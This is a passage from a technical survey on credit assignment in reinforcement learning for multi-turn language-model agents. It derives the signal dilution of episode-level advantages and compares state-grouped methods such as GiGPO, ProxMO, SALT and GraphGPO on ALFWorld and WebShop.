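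None of these accounts includes an experiment that changes only the ratio. The GLM-5 team reports that its simpler ratio made training more stable, but gives no figures. Bai and colleagues' result suggests the opposite, because a mask on a single combined ratio can drop tokens merely for being old. Their agents and models were much smaller, though, and nobody has compared the two approaches at the scale of these three models. The recipes worked well enough to train large models, but that is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

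### When short episodes finish first

Importance ratios can't correct for trajectories that never reach the trainer. Suppose 100 workers start at the same time, and half of their episodes take 5 minutes and half take 20. If the trainer uses the first 50 trajectories to finish, its first batch contains only short ones. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* warns that if short episodes also succeed more often, the model may learn a false link between length and reward.

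Upstage generates several batches' worth of trajectories before the first update, so that long episodes have time to finish. At each step, the system sorts the waiting trajectories by length, divides them into bins and takes the oldest trajectory from each bin, before it expires.

The startup bias would fade if every episode eventually entered training, because in the long run episodes finish in the same proportions in which they start. An age limit can make the bias permanent. If new weights arrive every 10 minutes and the limit is five versions, an episode that runs for much more than an hour is always too old. Sorting by length doesn't help, because the missing episodes are not in the buffer. Excluding them changes the objective in the same way as leaving out time-outs, which can make a slow method look better than it is.

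Closing a group early causes a related error. If two of eight runs succeed and both are among the first four to finish, a baseline computed from those four is 0.5 instead of 0.25. Each success then gets an advantage of 0.5 instead of 0.75, before any division by the standard deviation. Waiting for the whole group avoids this error, but the early runs are then more outdated when they are used for training.

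## Why one score per episode says little about single turns

In the February 29 example, Runs A and C have the same first three turns and differ only in the edit at turn 4 and what followed it. GRPO gives those three turns an advantage of +1.73 in Run A and −0.58 in Run C, although they were equally useful in both.

### The sum of all the turns

Suppose the policy fixes this bug in 25% of its attempts. As before, its chance of success is 58% at the start of turn 4, 90% after the correct edit and 10% after the wrong one. We can measure what each part of a run contributed by how much it changed that chance.

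| Part of the run | Run A | Run C |
|---|---|---|
| Turns 1 to 3 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| The edit at turn 4 | +0.32 | −0.48 |
| Everything afterwards | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Sum (return minus 0.25) | +0.75 | −0.25 |

The last row is the episode's advantage before GRPO divides it by the standard deviation, and training applies that sum to every turn. In general, when the only reward comes at the end,

$$R(\tau)-V(h_1)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}A(h_t,a_t)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(h_{t+1})-Q(h_t,a_t)\big],$$

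where $V(h_{T+1})$ stands for the return itself. The first sum adds up the per-turn advantages. The second is luck, or how much better or worse the environment's responses turned out than expected.

If two runs in a group share an opening word for word, GRPO does a little better than this, because the two updates to the opening add up. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves that this is equivalent to giving each run, for the shared part, the mean return of all the runs that share it. For the opening of A and C this mean is 0.5, which gives an advantage of +0.58 in each run. The proof assumes equal weights for all tokens and one optimizer step per batch. If the loss averages per trajectory, the shorter Run A's tokens get more weight and the equivalence fails.

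Sullivan and Koller report that runs often share an opening when a 1.5-billion-parameter model trains on mathematics problems. Runs by agents that reason freely before each command probably share much less, since one different word ends the shared opening even if the commands are identical. Sullivan and Koller also consider it a flaw that the opening of a successful run can get a negative advantage when most runs with that opening failed. But a negative advantage is reasonable credit for the opening if other openings do better.

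### A poor estimate of the advantage, an unbiased gradient

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split the episode's advantage from the point of view of a single turn:

$$R-\mathbb{E}[R]=\underbrace{R-Q(h_t,a_t)}_{\text{what came later}}+\underbrace{A(h_t,a_t)}_{\text{this turn}}+\underbrace{V(h_t)-\mathbb{E}[R]}_{\text{what came before}}.$$

At turn 4 of Run A, the three terms are 0.10, 0.32 and 0.33. The first and third terms can outweigh the second and give the total the opposite sign. This happens at the opening of Run C, which should get +0.33 but gets −0.25. Li and colleagues call the third term a bias of the group baseline, and Mishra and colleagues also use "bias" for the similar difference they found in tasks with a reward at every turn.

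As both papers say, the episode score is a biased estimate of a turn's advantage. The gradient stays unbiased, however, because the bias depends only on things fixed before the model writes its output. Mishra and colleagues prove that subtracting a baseline that depends on the state leaves the gradient unbiased, a few pages before they describe the bias in the advantage estimate. That bias can grow linearly, as they report, only if rewards arrive during the episode. With a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, it always lies between −1 and 1.

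The second turn of the two-turn example shows the cancellation. The last two columns list each advantage multiplied by the score for $\theta_2$, which is 0.5 if the turn is correct and −0.5 if it is wrong.

| Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Exact advantage of turn 2 | Return minus 0.25 | Exact × score | Return-based × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| right | wrong | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
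| wrong | right | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.125 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |

The return-based number is too high by 0.25 after a right first turn and too low by 0.25 after a wrong one. The last two columns still both average 0.125, the correct derivative, but using the return doubles the variance from 0.016 to 0.031.

The offsets cancel only because the update is proportional to the advantage. Clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently, and some methods train only on successful runs. In those cases, an offset large enough to change the advantage's sign can change the expected update.

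### Where real gradient bias comes from

Most gradient bias in agent training comes from other parts of the method, and collecting more episodes doesn't remove it.

| Cause | Effect on the expected update |
|---|---|
| Dividing by the group's standard deviation | Gives extra weight to very easy and very hard tasks |
| Dividing each trajectory's loss by its length | Favors quick successes and slow failures |
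| Correcting old data with token ratios | Ignores changes in how the policy reaches a history and how it continues afterwards |
| Leaving out time-outs or outdated episodes | Makes methods that often run long look better than they are |
| Discounting later rewards without the outer factor | May not follow the gradient of any objective |
| Training on a different history from the one the model received | Computes probabilities for a situation the policy never faced |

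Li and colleagues analyze the last of these in detail. Suppose an agent wrote a token with probability 0.5 when its prompt contained only the most recent turns. If the training code then restores the full history, the same model might give the token a probability of 0.8, so the importance ratio is 1.6 before any update. With a positive advantage and a 20% limit, clipping immediately removes the token from the update. If the code instead computes both probabilities from the full history, the ratio starts at 1 and the problem isn't visible, but the sample still comes from the wrong distribution. Li and colleagues expect the error to grow in later turns, as the prompt omits more of the past. Storing the exact prompt for each turn avoids it.

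### Routine turns and critical turns

The episode score's only drawback may be the variance it adds. Pernot and Retault (2026) argue in *Drowning in Routine* that the amount depends less on the length of an episode than on how many of its turns matter.

A state is routine if the distribution of the final return is the same for every action the policy might take there, and critical otherwise. A coding agent is in a critical state when it chooses which file to patch. Its state is close to routine once it has decided to look at the failing tests, because it has nearly the same chance of fixing the bug whether it runs the whole suite, runs one test or reads a saved log. The decision density $\rho$ is the expected number of critical turns divided by the total number of turns. It depends on the policy as well as on the task, since a turn becomes routine when the policy no longer considers any action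 that would make a difference.

Routine turns contribute nothing to the expected gradient. Let $\hat A$ be the run's advantage, and hold the other runs in its group fixed. At a routine turn, the average of $\hat A$ is some constant $c$ whichever output the model writes, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,\big|\,h\big]=c\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid h)=c\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

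This applies to GRPO's normalized advantage, even though the normalization includes the run's own return, because the return at a routine turn doesn't depend on the output. The definition of a routine turn requires equal distributions of returns, not just equal averages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. This makes the advantage a nonlinear function of the return, so two actions with the same average return could have different average advantages. If the only possible returns are 0 and 1, equal averages are enough.

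In any single episode, however, the product isn't zero. Training makes all of a run's routine outputs more probable if the run succeeds and less probable if it fails, for no good reason. Exact per-turn advantages are zero at every routine turn, so they don't change the probabilities of these outputs. Pernot and Retault call the loss of efficiency from using one score per episode "signal dilution".

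### How fast the noise grows

The effect is easy to calculate in a variant of the two-turn example where a single parameter controls every choice, much as a language model uses the same weights at every turn. Two turns have to be right, and the others are coin flips between equivalent commands. The correct derivative is 0.25, however many coin flips there are. The signal-to-noise ratio below is this derivative divided by the standard deviation of an estimate from one episode.

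| Total turns | Decision density | Signal-to-noise, episode score | Signal-to-noise, exact advantages | Episodes until signal equals noise, episode score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.82 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 2 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 2 | 75 |

Each turn adds 0.047 to the variance of the estimate based on the episode score, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of turns. With exact advantages, the variance stays at 0.016.

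Pernot and Retault prove the general version. They keep the critical turns fixed and add routine ones, and show that

$$\frac{\text{signal-to-noise with exact turn advantages}}{\text{signal-to-noise with the episode score}}\;\propto\;\rho^{-1/2}.$$

With 4 critical turns in 100, $\rho$ is 0.04 and the factor is 5, so the ratio is 5 times worse than it would be with the same four decisions and no routine turns. Averaging $n$ episodes improves the ratio only by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so making up the difference takes 25 times as many episodes.

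The law assumes that adding routine turns leaves the critical part of the task unchanged, including the size of its gradient. It also assumes that the advantages don't vanish in episodes with many routine turns, as they do when every run in a group gets the same return. Finally, it assumes that routine turns keep producing noise at a steady rate. If the policy runs the same command with near certainty, the score of that command is close to zero and so is its noise. Pernot and Retault consider this a serious limit late in training, when policies often become less varied. When these assumptions fail, turn-level credit usually helps less than the law predicts, and they describe $\rho^{-1/2}$ as an upper envelope.

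For language models, the condition about near-certain actions may fail less often than it seems. An agent that always runs the same test command can still introduce it in many different words, and each choice of wording has its own score. Most of these choices are routine in the same sense. This could partly explain why lowering the weight of reasoning tokens helped in the ActFocus experiments, although nobody has tested this.

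A critic's mistakes also bring back some of the noise. If its errors average to zero and add noise of variance $\sigma^2$ per turn, the gain from turn-level credit is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho+\sigma^2}$, where $\rho$ is the decision density. Ignoring the constants, a density of 0.04 gives a factor of 5 with a perfect critic, 3.5 with $\sigma^2=0.04$ and 1.9 with $\sigma^2=0.25$. Once the critic's noise variance exceeds the decision density, making decisions rarer hardly increases the gain. The formula doesn't cover systematic errors, which can send the update in the wrong direction.

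### The Diluted Doors experiments

To test the law, Pernot and Retault built an environment called Diluted Doors, where they can set the decision density exactly. At each of four critical turns, the agent chooses among four doors, one of which is correct. Up to 50 routine turns follow each door, and in these the agent chooses among four paths that lead to identical places. The longest episodes therefore have 204 turns and a density of 1/51. The final reward is the share of correct doors, so a wrong door doesn't end the episode or stop later correct choices from counting. The policy is a tiny transformer with 30,000 parameters.

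The first experiment measured the gradients of untrained policies, for which the exact values can be calculated. With no routine turns, the signal-to-noise ratio was 2.30 times as high with exact turn advantages as with a group-relative episode score. At a density of 1/51, it was 17.41 times as high. A fitted power law had an exponent of −0.508, close to the predicted −0.5, and explained 99.9% of the variation. Exact turn advantages give a higher signal-to-noise ratio even without routine turns because the episode score at one door also includes the results of the other three.

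The second experiment trained the policies until their mean reward reached 0.9.

| Decision density | Steps with episode scores | Steps with turn advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76–78 | 76–78 |
| 1/51 | about 225 | about 102 |

The 17-fold difference in signal-to-noise thus led to a roughly twofold difference in training steps. Pernot and Retault did not expect the two ratios to match, because they measure different quantities and the second experiment used estimated values instead of exact ones. The learning-rate schedule may also have narrowed the gap. The rate rose gradually over the first 50 steps, so even a run with a perfect gradient could hardly have finished much earlier than the faster runs.

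Counting steps also leaves out the computation needed to estimate the turn advantages. The training code estimated the value of each visited state from eight fresh rollouts. For a 204-turn episode, that is about 1,600 extra rollouts, and each of the roughly 102 training steps needed at least one such episode. The episode-score method used 16 rollouts per step, so its additional 123 steps took only about 2,000 rollouts in total. Pernot and Retault estimated the values this way to control their quality, not as a practical method. The experiment shows how much training could gain from better credit assignment if the estimates took little computation, but it doesn't show that better credit assignment saves computation overall.

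### How many turns matter in real agents

Pernot and Retault ran no experiments with language-model agents and note that nobody has measured their decision density. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the closest available measurement in *CARL*, which studied an agent that answers questions by searching the web. They took 294 states from 70 tasks, sampled new actions at each state, and let the model finish each attempt by always picking its most likely next token. The choice of action had almost no effect on the reward at more than half of the states, but the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4 at about 10% of them.

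If these figures carry over, the density is between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on how small an effect still counts. The factor $\rho^{-1/2}$ would then be between 1.4 and 3.2, which is noticeable but moderate. These episodes were short, with about four states per task, and a coding agent with 70 turns could have a much lower density. Finishing each attempt with the most likely tokens also differs from training, where the policy samples its tokens, so a choice may matter under one procedure but not the other.

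Some unproductive turns do harm. *ProAS* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared the actions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a graph of valid steps built from successful runs. In episodes that succeeded under GRPO, 41.6% of the actions in ALFWorld and 39.6% of those in WebShop matched no valid step, yet GRPO reinforced all of them. The net effect over many episodes is less clear, because if such actions lower the chance of success, they should be more frequent in failed runs, where GRPO discourages them. These percentages therefore measure errors in individual updates. They don't show that training makes the bad actions more common overall.

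### When the episode score is good enough

The law also predicts that trajectory-level training should do about as well as turn-level training when most turns are critical, because there is then little noise from routine turns to remove. In Diluted Doors, the two methods needed the same number of steps in this case. Turn-level credit also helps less when the critic is poor or the policy has settled its routine choices, so long episodes alone are not a good reason to add a critic.

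Assigning credit to the wrong turns can be worse than spreading it evenly. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) compared several ways of distributing the advantage of a graded episode reward. Task success averaged 6.3 percentage points lower when the advantage was moved onto turns that made visible progress than when every turn received the same advantage. It was lower in four of five training runs, and a measure of partial success was lower in all five. The deficit also appeared on BFCL V3, a tool-use benchmark, and remained when both methods assigned the same total credit. A plausible explanation is that concentrating the advantage stops training turns that matter without making visible progress, such as those that rule out a wrong idea.

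How finely the scorer graded each episode also mattered in the same experiments. The graded reward with even credit beat a reward of 0 or 1 by 5.2 points of task success. In four of five runs, the 0-or-1 reward left the policy worse than before training. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that outcome rewards alone can be enough for long interactive tasks if training also addresses other causes of stalling, such as groups in which every run gets the same score. A team whose agent isn't learning might check for such groups before blaming how credit is assigned to turns.

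### Is the signal 100 times worse after 100 turns?

Zhang argues that the variance of the gradient grows in proportion to the number of turns. The noise in a signal-to-noise ratio is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, so if one critical turn is surrounded by 99 routine ones, the ratio falls by a factor of about 10. Making up for this takes about 100 times as many episodes. Zhang applies the factor of 100 to the ratio itself, writing that with 100 turns and a reward of 0 or 1, the ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task.

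A later passage of the same survey rejects any general multiplier based only on length, because the variance also depends on the baseline, on which trajectories occur and on how the scores of different actions are correlated. Other work supports this more careful claim. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) compares the growing variance of the summed scores to a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) proves that with returns between 0 and 1, the variance relative to the squared gradient grows at most linearly with the number of turns if the scores stay bounded and the gradient doesn't shrink. In the control tasks it examined, the gradient grew with episode length, so a stronger signal partly offset the extra noise.

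The gradient can also shrink, and then the situation is worse than a square-root law suggests. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) models tasks in which each point depends on a set of prerequisites, each of which succeeds with a fixed probability $p$. If an episode succeeds only when $d$ such points all go right, the success rate is $p^d$. With one shared parameter and no baseline, the signal-to-noise ratio of REINFORCE is

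$$\sqrt{\frac{p^d}{1-p^d}}.$$

For $p=0.9$, ten points give a success rate of 35% and a ratio of 0.73. Fifty points give a success rate of 0.5% and a ratio of 0.07, so with five times as many turns the ratio falls to about a tenth. Dilution doesn't cause this drop, because every turn here is critical. Exact advantages would reduce the noise, but they also weaken in such a task, because few episodes get far enough for the policy to learn anything about the later points. Graded rewards or easier starting tasks address this more directly.

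### What the credit of a turn means

So far, the credit of a turn has meant its advantage, a comparison with what the policy usually achieves from the same history. Zhang's survey asks for a more explicit definition. It restores the complete state $z$ that existed just before the turn, takes one of two actions, and compares the results:

$$\Delta(a,a';z)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{restore }z,\text{ take }a]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{restore }z,\text{ take }a'].$$

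Both sides of the comparison must use the same scorer and the same policy to finish the episode. For a coding agent, the state includes the files and running processes as well as the text.

The number depends on all of these choices. At turn 4 of the February 29 example, the correct edit is worth 0.8 more than the wrong edit, but only 0.32 more than the policy's average action. If a stronger model took over after the edit and succeeded in 95% of cases after the correct edit and 70% after the wrong one, the correct edit would be worth only 0.25 more than the wrong one. A claim that one turn "caused" a success therefore needs to specify the alternative action and the policy that continues afterwards.

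Zhang proves that text logs alone can leave even the sign of this difference undetermined. In an invented example, an agent gets a database error and either retries or switches to a backup. In the logs, it succeeds 60% of the time after retrying and 40% after switching, which seems to favor retrying. But suppose the model also received a warning signal missing from the logs, so it usually retried when the server was healthy and usually switched when the server was overloaded.

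| State of the server | Share of retries made in this state | Share of switches made in this state | Success after retrying | Success after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 80% | 20% | 70% | 80% |
| Overloaded | 20% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| In the logs | | | 60% | 40% |

Switching is better by 10 points in both server states, but the logs would look the same if the server's state made no difference and retrying were 20 points better. Collecting more logs of the same kind would not distinguish these two cases.

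This particular problem disappears if the logs contain everything the model received and a single fixed policy wrote all the outputs. The model's choice is then random given its prompt, so among episodes with the same prompt, a hidden state can't influence both the choice and the result. Comparing many such episodes would give the correct average effect of the choice. But an agent rarely receives the same long prompt twice, and the average may not apply to the hidden state of a particular run.

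Training on episode scores can work even when nobody can tell from an episode which turn decided the outcome, because the policy gradient depends only on an output's average effect over everything that could be true given the prompt. Training adds up many noisy estimates of this gradient without reliably assigning credit to any single turn.

The survey sorts claims about credit into four levels of evidence, and says that a method can be useful at any level as long as people don't claim more for it than the evidence at that level supports.

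| Level | What it could mean for turn 4 |
|---|---|
| Intervention from a restored state | Restore the container and run both edits to the end |
| Causal estimate from logs | Compare logged runs, with reasons to think that nothing unrecorded affected both the choice and the result, and that both choices occur often enough |
| Counterfactual from a model | Ask a language model how the run would have gone with the other edit |
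| Prediction or proxy | Use a number that tends to go along with success, such as the policy's uncertainty |

Ding and colleagues ran two small tests at the first level. From one fixed state in ALFWorld, they ran 50 continuations with the original history and 50 with four useless steps inserted into it. The simulated house was identical in both cases, but the success rate fell from 82% to 58% with the extra steps. The standard error of that difference is about 9 points, so the effect is probably real, at least for this state. The drop also shows that the agent's accumulated text is part of the state, and that a step with no effect on the house can still do harm.

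For the other test, they took one failed episode, went back to four different turns, blocked the original action and ran 50 continuations from each.

| Turns without progress from that point on | Success rate after blocking the action |
|---|---|
| 47 | 24% |
| 23 | 16% |
| 11 | 10% |
| 4 | 0% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that training should penalize actions more heavily when more wasted turns follow them. However, the test doesn't separate the harm done by an action from the time remaining after it. Intervening before 47 wasted turns also leaves the agent at least 47 turns to recover, while the last intervention may leave only a few.

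Even with careful interventions, comparing two actions can take many runs. If both actions succeed about half the time, estimating the difference in their success rates with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 200 continuations of each. The difference between the two edits at turn 4 is large enough to show up after a handful of continuations.

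## Comparing actions taken from the same state

Runs A and C of the February 29 example have the same history until turn 4, where they make different edits, so comparing their results gives some evidence about those edits. The comparison needs no critic, and no extra rollouts if both runs are already in the batch.

### GiGPO step by step

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), which Feng and colleagues published in May 2025, adds this comparison to GRPO. It starts with the usual group of runs on one task and computes each run's episode advantage $A^E$. It then uses a lookup table keyed by environment state to collect all turns with an identical state into a state group. A state group can contain turns from different runs and repeated visits within one run.

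For each turn, the code computes the discounted reward from that turn onward:

$$G^{\gamma}_{i,t}=\sum_{k=t}^{T_i}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_{i,k}.$$

It then normalizes this number within the state group and adds the result to the episode advantage:

$$A^S_{i,t}=\frac{G^{\gamma}_{i,t}-\mu_s}{\sigma_s},\qquad A_{i,t}=A^E_i+\omega A^S_{i,t}.$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation within the state group. Feng and colleagues use $\gamma=0.95$ and $\omega=1$, and also test a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A turn whose state never recurs has a step advantage of zero, so GiGPO treats it as GRPO would.

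At turn 4, Run A is one turn from its reward, so its return is 0.95. Run C's return is 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.475, so the step advantages are +1 for Run A and −1 for Run C. The full calculation below assumes that no states repeat except the ones these runs share at the start.

| Turn | Runs in the state group | Step advantage, A and C | Total advantage, A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
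| 1 | A, B, C, D | +1.73 and −0.58 | +3.46 and −1.15 |
| 2 and 3 | A, C | +1 and −1 | +2.73 and −1.58 |
| 4 | A, C | +1 and −1 | +2.73 and −1.58 |
| Later | none | 0 and 0 | +1.73 and −0.58 |

The step advantages are +1 and −1 at turns 2, 3 and 4, even though the runs acted identically at turns 2 and 3 and made different edits at turn 4. This is because GiGPO compares what happened after each visit without checking whether the actions differed. At turns 2 and 3, the +1 and −1 apply to identical outputs, so they cancel when the updates are added. At turn 4 they apply to different outputs, so the gap between the correct and the wrong edit widens from 2.31 under GRPO to 4.31 under GiGPO.

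### What the discount contributes

The discount doesn't affect the comparison at turn 4. Without it, Run A's return would be 1 instead of 0.95, and the normalized advantages would still be +1 and −1.

It matters when several visits to a state lead to success. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a WebShop search page. One run clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right one and succeeds, while another run clicks "Next" and fails. If going back and buying take one turn each, the three choices compare like this:

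| Choice on the search page | Return, $\gamma=1$ | Return, $\gamma=0.95$ | Step advantage, $\gamma=1$ | Step advantage, $\gamma=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right item | 1 | 0.95 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Wrong item, corrected later | 1 | 0.86 | +0.71 | +0.60 |
| Next page | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −1.41 |

The final outcome separates the choice in the failed run from the other two. The right item ranks above the wrong one only because of the discount, and the difference is small. The wrong click still gets a positive advantage because its run recovered from it.

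When every run succeeds, the discount alone determines how the actions are ranked. Suppose two runs leave the same state and earn their reward on the 5th and 10th turn from there, giving returns of 0.81 and 0.63. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of only ±0.09, but dividing by the standard deviation raises them to ±1, the same as for one success and one failure. GiGPO can therefore learn from groups that give GRPO no signal, but it learns from them only to succeed in fewer turns.

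### Results on ALFWorld and WebShop

Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct for 150 iterations, each with 16 tasks and eight runs per task. The table gives success rates averaged over three random seeds.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
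| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| GiGPO, no division by $\sigma$ | 86.1% | 90.2% | 67.4% | 75.2% |

The gains over GRPO are about 13 points on ALFWorld and 7 to 11 on WebShop, with standard deviations across seeds of 1 to 5 points. Grouping the states and computing the step advantages took 0.54 seconds in an iteration of about 363 seconds. This overhead is negligible, though it is roughly 0.15% of the iteration, not the "less than 0.002%" stated in the paper.

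In an ablation with the 1.5B model, removing the step term lowered performance most on WebShop and the harder household tasks, while removing the episode term lowered it substantially on every task. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) repeated the second test in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* and got a different result. Without the episode term, GiGPO scored 91.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 90.9% for the full method, and 73.2% on WebShop, compared with 73.8%. The difference was large only on Sokoban, where success fell from 76.9% to 62.5%. The episode term is the only signal for turns whose states don't repeat, so its importance probably depends on how many such turns there are.

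### Missing matches and false matches

GiGPO needs states that repeat exactly. In the ALFWorld runs of Feng and colleagues, fewer than 35% of state groups contained only one turn. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, counted turns instead of groups and found that 30% to 36% had no match. ALFWorld makes exact matches more likely because it describes a cabinet in the same words each time. A coding agent's test output may include the elapsed time, which is enough to prevent an exact match.

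Many repeated states come from poor behavior. At iteration 10, more than 20% of the state groups had at least ten members, because an untrained policy issues invalid commands and walks in circles. By iteration 140, most groups had six to eight members, about one per run. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the policy had become consistent. That consistency also means many groups probably contained the same action several times, leaving few different actions to compare.

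Identical observations can also come from different situations. In a WebShop episode that Feng and colleagues print in full, the agent opens a shirt's page, selects a color, selects a size and then clicks "Buy Now". The page has the same text before the agent selects anything as after it has selected both options. If the code matches on this text and no other turn has the same page, the color selection, with a return of 0.90, gets a step advantage of −1, and the purchase, with a return of 1, gets +1. The step term therefore discourages selecting the color, even though the request required it.

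False matches between different runs do less harm than false matches within a run. The other runs' returns don't depend on what this run does next, so a poor match adds noise but doesn't by itself favor one action over another. When a run visits the same state twice, the first action affects both the later return and whether the second visit happens at all. In a successful run with one final reward, the earlier visit always has the lower discounted return. Comparing the two visits therefore discourages loops, which is useful, but it also discourages necessary actions that leave the visible text unchanged.

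### Stricter and softer matching

One response is to require more of the history to match. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization (HGPO), by Shuo He and colleagues, which groups turns at several history depths. A turn can belong to a large group that shares only the current observation and to smaller groups that also share the preceding turns. The smaller groups give fairer comparisons, but their averages are noisier. Under the same framework, the success rate on ALFWorld rose from 93.3% with GiGPO to 94.9% with HGPO for the 1.5B model, and from 95.6% to 96.0% for the 7B model. On WebShop, it rose from 73.2% to 78.1% and from 77.8% to 79.3%, respectively. Mismatched histories therefore seem to matter more on WebShop, which fits the shirt example.

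Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization (ProxMO) goes the other way and lets similar states count in part. Fang and colleagues represent each state by its word counts, with more weight on rare words, and measure the similarity of two states on a scale from 0 to 1. The baseline is a weighted average of returns:

$$b_{i,t}=\sum_j w_{ij}\,G^{\gamma}_{j,t},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(i,k)/0.1}}.$$

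An identical state gets 7.4 times the weight of a state with similarity 0.8, and 148 times the weight of one with similarity 0.5. The formula compares each turn only with the same-numbered turn in the other runs, whereas GiGPO can match turn 4 of one run with turn 9 of another.

This only partly solves the problem of unmatched turns, although Fang and colleagues say it eliminates the problem. The average used as a turn's baseline includes the turn's own return at full similarity. If the seven other runs each have a similarity of 0.5, that return makes up 95% of the baseline, and the turn's step advantage is close to zero. At a similarity of 0.8, it makes up 51%, and the comparison is useful. Similar words can also have opposite meanings, as in "1 test passed" and "1 test failed".

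With the 1.5B model, ProxMO reached 90.6% on ALFWorld and 67.1% on WebShop, compared with 85.2% and 62.3% for GiGPO in the same study. ProxMO also adjusts episode advantages by task difficulty, and Fang and colleagues report that removing this adjustment lowered success in every category of household task. With their settings, however, the adjustment changes an advantage by at most 2.3%. Such a small change seems unlikely to have a consistent effect, so some of the reported differences may be random variation between runs.

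### Joining the runs into a graph

A group of runs can also form a graph, with states as nodes and actions as links. *SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) merges two turns if their starting state, action and resulting state all match. The merged turns get the average of their episode advantages, and all other turns keep their own. In the four-run example, the first three turns of Runs A and C merge and get +0.58 in both runs, while the two edits keep +1.73 and −0.58.

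GRPO's updates for identical text already add up to the same total, as Sullivan and Koller proved for equal token weights. SALT can still change the update when two runs issue the same command after different reasoning, or when clipping or length weights change the sum. It doesn't compare the two edits with each other, so the signal at turn 4 is no stronger than under GRPO.

A state in SALT consists of the last $h$ actions and observations. With $h=1$, the method merged situations that were different and performed worse. Setting $h$ to 2 or 3 worked much better, and $h=5$ left few merges. SALT also needs enough runs to merge. It did slightly worse than GRPO with groups of 4 runs, but better with groups of 8, 12 and 16.

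Text rarely repeats exactly in AppWorld, a set of nine simulated consumer apps, so SALT matched states there by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning). With a 32-billion-parameter model, SALT raised GRPO's success rate from 61.5% to 66.2% on the normal test set and from 36.3% to 36.8% on the harder one.

GraphGPO, the method of Cheng and colleagues, uses the graph to measure progress. It finds the shortest path from each state to success, even if the path combines pieces of different runs, and gives an action more reward if it leads closer to success. With $d(s')$ as the distance from the resulting state and $c$ as the cost of the action, usually 1, the reward is

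$$R^G=r_{\text{succ}}\;\omega^{\,d(s')+c},\qquad 0<\omega<1.$$

In this formula, $\omega$ is a discount on distance. A state with no known path to success counts as one step farther away than the most distant state with a known path. The code then normalizes the rewards of all actions taken from the same state and adds the episode advantage.

This can give credit for good steps in failed runs. The first turn of Run C leads to a state from which Run A succeeded, so that turn gets a positive graph advantage, while the first turns of B and D get negative ones. Cheng and colleagues found that early in ALFWorld training, 22% of the steps in failed runs made progress toward the goal and 65% of the steps in successful runs did not.

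The shortest path reflects the best continuation that any run found, not what the policy usually achieves. If one run in eight escapes from a bad position by luck, that position still counts as close to the goal. Cheng and colleagues prove their two results only for deterministic environments. False matches are also more harmful in a graph. If the shirt's page before the selections were merged with the page after them, the graph would contain a one-step path to success by clicking "Buy Now" immediately, although no run succeeded that way.

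GraphGPO's largest gain over GiGPO was on Sokoban, which is deterministic and fully visible, where it scored 87.0% against 76.9%. On ALFWorld it gained only 1 to 2 points. Adding dynamic sampling to GiGPO raised the 1.5B model's success rate on ALFWorld by 5.5 points, so replacing groups whose episodes all earned the same reward helped more there than the graph did.

### How much weight to give the local comparison

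GiGPO adds the two advantages in the same proportion at every turn. Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment (GACA) gives the step advantage more weight where the model's output was more surprising. Let $H_t$ be the average of $-\log\pi$ over the tokens of an output, and let $c_t$ be $H_t$ divided by its mean over the run. The combined advantage is

$$A_t=(1-\lambda_t)A^E+\lambda_t A^S_t,\qquad \lambda_t=\min(0.5+0.25\,c_t,\;1).$$

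The idea is that a surprising output often marks a turn where the policy might have acted differently. A test with 32 pairs of states partly supports this. Two new outputs sampled from the same state led to different commands 17.9% of the time in the higher-scoring states and 10.4% of the time in the lower-scoring ones.

The researchers compared several ways of mixing the two signals on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model.

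| Mixture | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Episode advantage only | 85.9% |
| Step advantage only | 84.6% |
| Half of each | 93.1% |
| Fixed 75% step advantage | 92.4% |
| GACA | 96.9% |
| GACA with the scores shuffled within each run | 88.5% |

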